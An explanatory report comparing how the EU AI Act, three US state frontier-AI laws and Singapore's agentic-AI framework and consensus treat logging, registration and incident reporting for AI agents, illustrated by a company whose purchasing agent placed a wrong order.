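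Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. The competitor that deletes its logs after 30 days would break the law if its agent were high-risk. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum, and financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. Logs kept for only six months would cover an invoice that arrives after six weeks, but not a problem that a yearly audit finds nine months after it happened.

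Ana's company may have almost nothing to keep if the vendor runs the scaffold on its own machines and so controls the logs. These two articles don't cover the payment service's records, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools and services. The agreement has to set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, which could include notice of model changes. None of these articles requires tamper-evident logs.

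Providers also have to register most Annex III systems in a database run by the Commission, much of which is public (Articles 49 and 71). Public authorities that deploy such systems have to register too, and may not use one that is missing from the database. The database can't replace a company's own agent registry, because an entry describes a product. If 500 companies used the same hiring agent, the database would contain one entry for it and wouldn't show which version each company was running.

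Providers can treat a system in an Annex III field as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. They must still document why and register the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the registration entries for these systems but kept the duty to register them.

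### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has to report it as soon as it has established a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

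| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A company that doesn't monitor its agent may become aware of an incident months late and still meet the reporting deadline. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It then has to investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Quarantining the agent in the registry would be a good way to comply. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities and any importer or distributor.

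Reports normally go to the national authority where the incident occurred. If one company or corporate group developed both the model and the system built on it, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead. Ana's company bought its agent from a vendor that uses another company's model, so a report about that agent would go to a national authority. If the model's developer had also built and sold the agent, the report would probably go to the AI Office.

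The Commission was due to publish guidance on these reports by August 2025 and issued a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* says the draft's examples suggest that the Commission interprets the duty broadly.

Fines for breaking the provider's or deployer's main duties, including those on logs and registration, can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The Omnibus extended this lower cap to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million. For a manufacturer with 700 employees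 and a turnover of 140 million euros, the maximum would fall from 15 million euros to 4.2 million. Article 73 isn't on the list of duties with this fine, so each member state sets its own penalty for a provider that doesn't report an incident.

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus postponed the duties on logs because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't postpone everything:

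| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Recording events and keeping logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products |
| Registration (Articles 49 and 71) | 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |

The last two dates are misleading because the Omnibus also postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 for incident reports, which matches the wording of the Act. But registration and incident reporting are formally in force for a category of systems that won't have a legal definition in force until December 2027. Providers probably don't have to register or report anything yet, though the Omnibus doesn't explicitly settle this.

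The Act also exempts high-risk systems that providers put on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type of system rather than to each copy, so a vendor that sold its first hiring agent in November 2027 could still sell the same agent to new customers in 2029 without meeting Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

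This rule is hard to apply to agents because a vendor may replace the model several times a year, and the Omnibus doesn't define how large a change must be to count as significant. If a new model counts, few agents will stay exempt for long. If it doesn't, an agent could remain exempt even if it behaves quite differently from the one first sold. In a dispute, the version history in an agent registry would be the obvious evidence.

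### Technical standards for logs

Article 12 is so general that providers need a technical standard that specifies what an adequate log contains. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has officially listed for this purpose, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, each provider has to argue on its own that its log is adequate.

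Two standards on logging are in preparation. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard that sets requirements for logging events in any AI system and a common structure for the logged information. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), it should make logs useful for monitoring and audits while dealing with security, privacy and performance. The second, prEN 18229-1, is a European standard written with the AI Act in mind.

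Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The project entry from the German standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, already dates the international standard 2026, so publication may be close. The European versions will take longer. ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for 14 June 2027, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 for that standard. Even if these dates hold, vendors would have only about six months to apply the standards before December 2027. A vendor designing its logs now would do better to start from the final draft of ISO/IEC 24970 than to wait.

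### US state laws on frontier developers

Three US states have laws for companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they manage safety risks and to report serious safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, and fines can reach 1 million dollars for a first violation. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first for a state law.

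None of these main duties requires logging each action an agent takes. An auditor in Illinois might ask to see such logs, but only to check a developer's own claims.

The laws also cover much larger harms than a misdirected order. In California, for example, developers must report losing control of a model if it causes death or injury. The AI company behind Ana's agent may well have to follow all three laws, but Ana's company and its vendor don't have to unless they develop such models themselves.

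### Singapore's framework and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It is for any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including agents bought from someone else. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

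Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and responsibility for end users. Mayer Brown (2026) gives more detail on accountability and technical controls. Organisations should divide responsibility among their own teams and, through contracts, with suppliers. They should decide which actions need a person's approval, log the agent's planning and reasoning so that people can check it, and give tools as few rights as possible. For Ana's order, requiring a person's approval would have been the most useful of these measures.

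The Singapore Consensus is a separate document, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries after a meeting in May 2026. Its companion report on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has ten principles. Under the one on auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. It divides the work as follows:

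| Who | What they should do | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developers | Build logging for inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and let users inspect what the agent did | The software vendor |
| Deployers | Adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident, and set up monitoring and alerts | Ana's company |
| Whoever runs the orchestration layer, which coordinates several agents | Keep the records consistent across agents and organisations | Ana's company, for the supplier search |

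This division is sensible because each party gets the work it can do. Ana's company can't easily add a missing tool-call record to the vendor's software, and the vendor can't decide who at the company may read the log. The part for users would also have helped Ana. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI proposal for a ledger of actions that users can check without approving each step. Ana saw only a message that the order had gone through, but a ledger would have shown her the supplier's name, perhaps in time to cancel.

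The division works less well between organisations, because nobody coordinates both the company and the payment service.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording, but it doesn't mention tampering, and the "relevant" events it covers may be far fewer than an investigator needs. Bengio and colleagues therefore overstate the Act's requirements when they conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

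### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must record or report | For how long | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | At least six months | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, registration | Providers, and deployers that are public authorities | An entry in the EU database | No period for logs | The same |
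| AI Act, incidents | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | No period for logs; reports due within 2 to 15 days | Set by each member state |
| California, New York and Illinois | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety frameworks and serious incidents, plus audits in Illinois | No period for agents' logs | Fines, such as up to 1 million dollars for a first violation in New York |
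| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Planning and reasoning, among other things | The organisation decides | None for ignoring the framework |
| Singapore Consensus | Nobody | Inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning | The organisation decides | None |

The most detailed list of what to record is in a non-binding document. The AI Act has the largest fines, but it is much vaguer about what a log must contain.

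### Is the purchasing agent high-risk?

An agent that buys pumps is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because buying pumps isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III. The size of the order makes no difference, even at 48 million euros. Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk either. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the kinds of technology that outside assessors are qualified to examine.

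The agent is unlikely to count as a safety component either. The Omnibus excludes systems used only for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A purchasing agent is several steps away from the machine, and engineers would normally check a part before fitting it, though someone could argue that a wrong pump might endanger people.

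The answer could change if Ana's colleagues asked the agent to choose self-employed technicians to install the pumps, because Annex III covers selecting people for work. By giving the system a new, high-risk purpose, the company might become its provider. It would then take over the provider's duties on logging, registration and incident reports, perhaps without anyone in purchasing realising it. The vendor would have to help with documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, as many vendors probably will. When the company compares the agent's real requests with its registered purpose, it should therefore look for any that involve choosing or assessing people.

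### Would any rule have guaranteed the records?

Even if the agent were high-risk and the postponed duties already applied, the investigators might not have what they need:

| Question | AI Act, if the agent were high-risk | Singapore Consensus, if everyone followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent placed the order? | The log would come from a known product, but needn't identify the running copy | Probably, since another of its principles is traceable identity |
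| Which version was running? | The log should help to identify substantial modifications, but that morning's edit to the instructions might not count as one | Mostly, because the inputs would include the instructions |
| On whose authority did it act? | Not necessarily, because the log has to name people only for biometric identification | Probably, since traceable identity includes delegated authority |
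| What happened? | Only the events the vendor considered relevant | Yes inside the company, but not at the payment service |

The state laws wouldn't help answer any of the four questions. The wrong order probably wouldn't be a serious incident under the AI Act, because the company lost money but nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. No authority would therefore receive a report or require an investigation.

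None of these binding rules would therefore have guaranteed the records of Ana's order. The AI Act may still improve them indirectly. A vendor that sells one scaffold for both hiring and purchasing will have to build automatic logging for its hiring customers in the EU, and has little reason to remove it from the purchasing version. Ana's company would then only have to turn on logging and decide how much of the log to keep.
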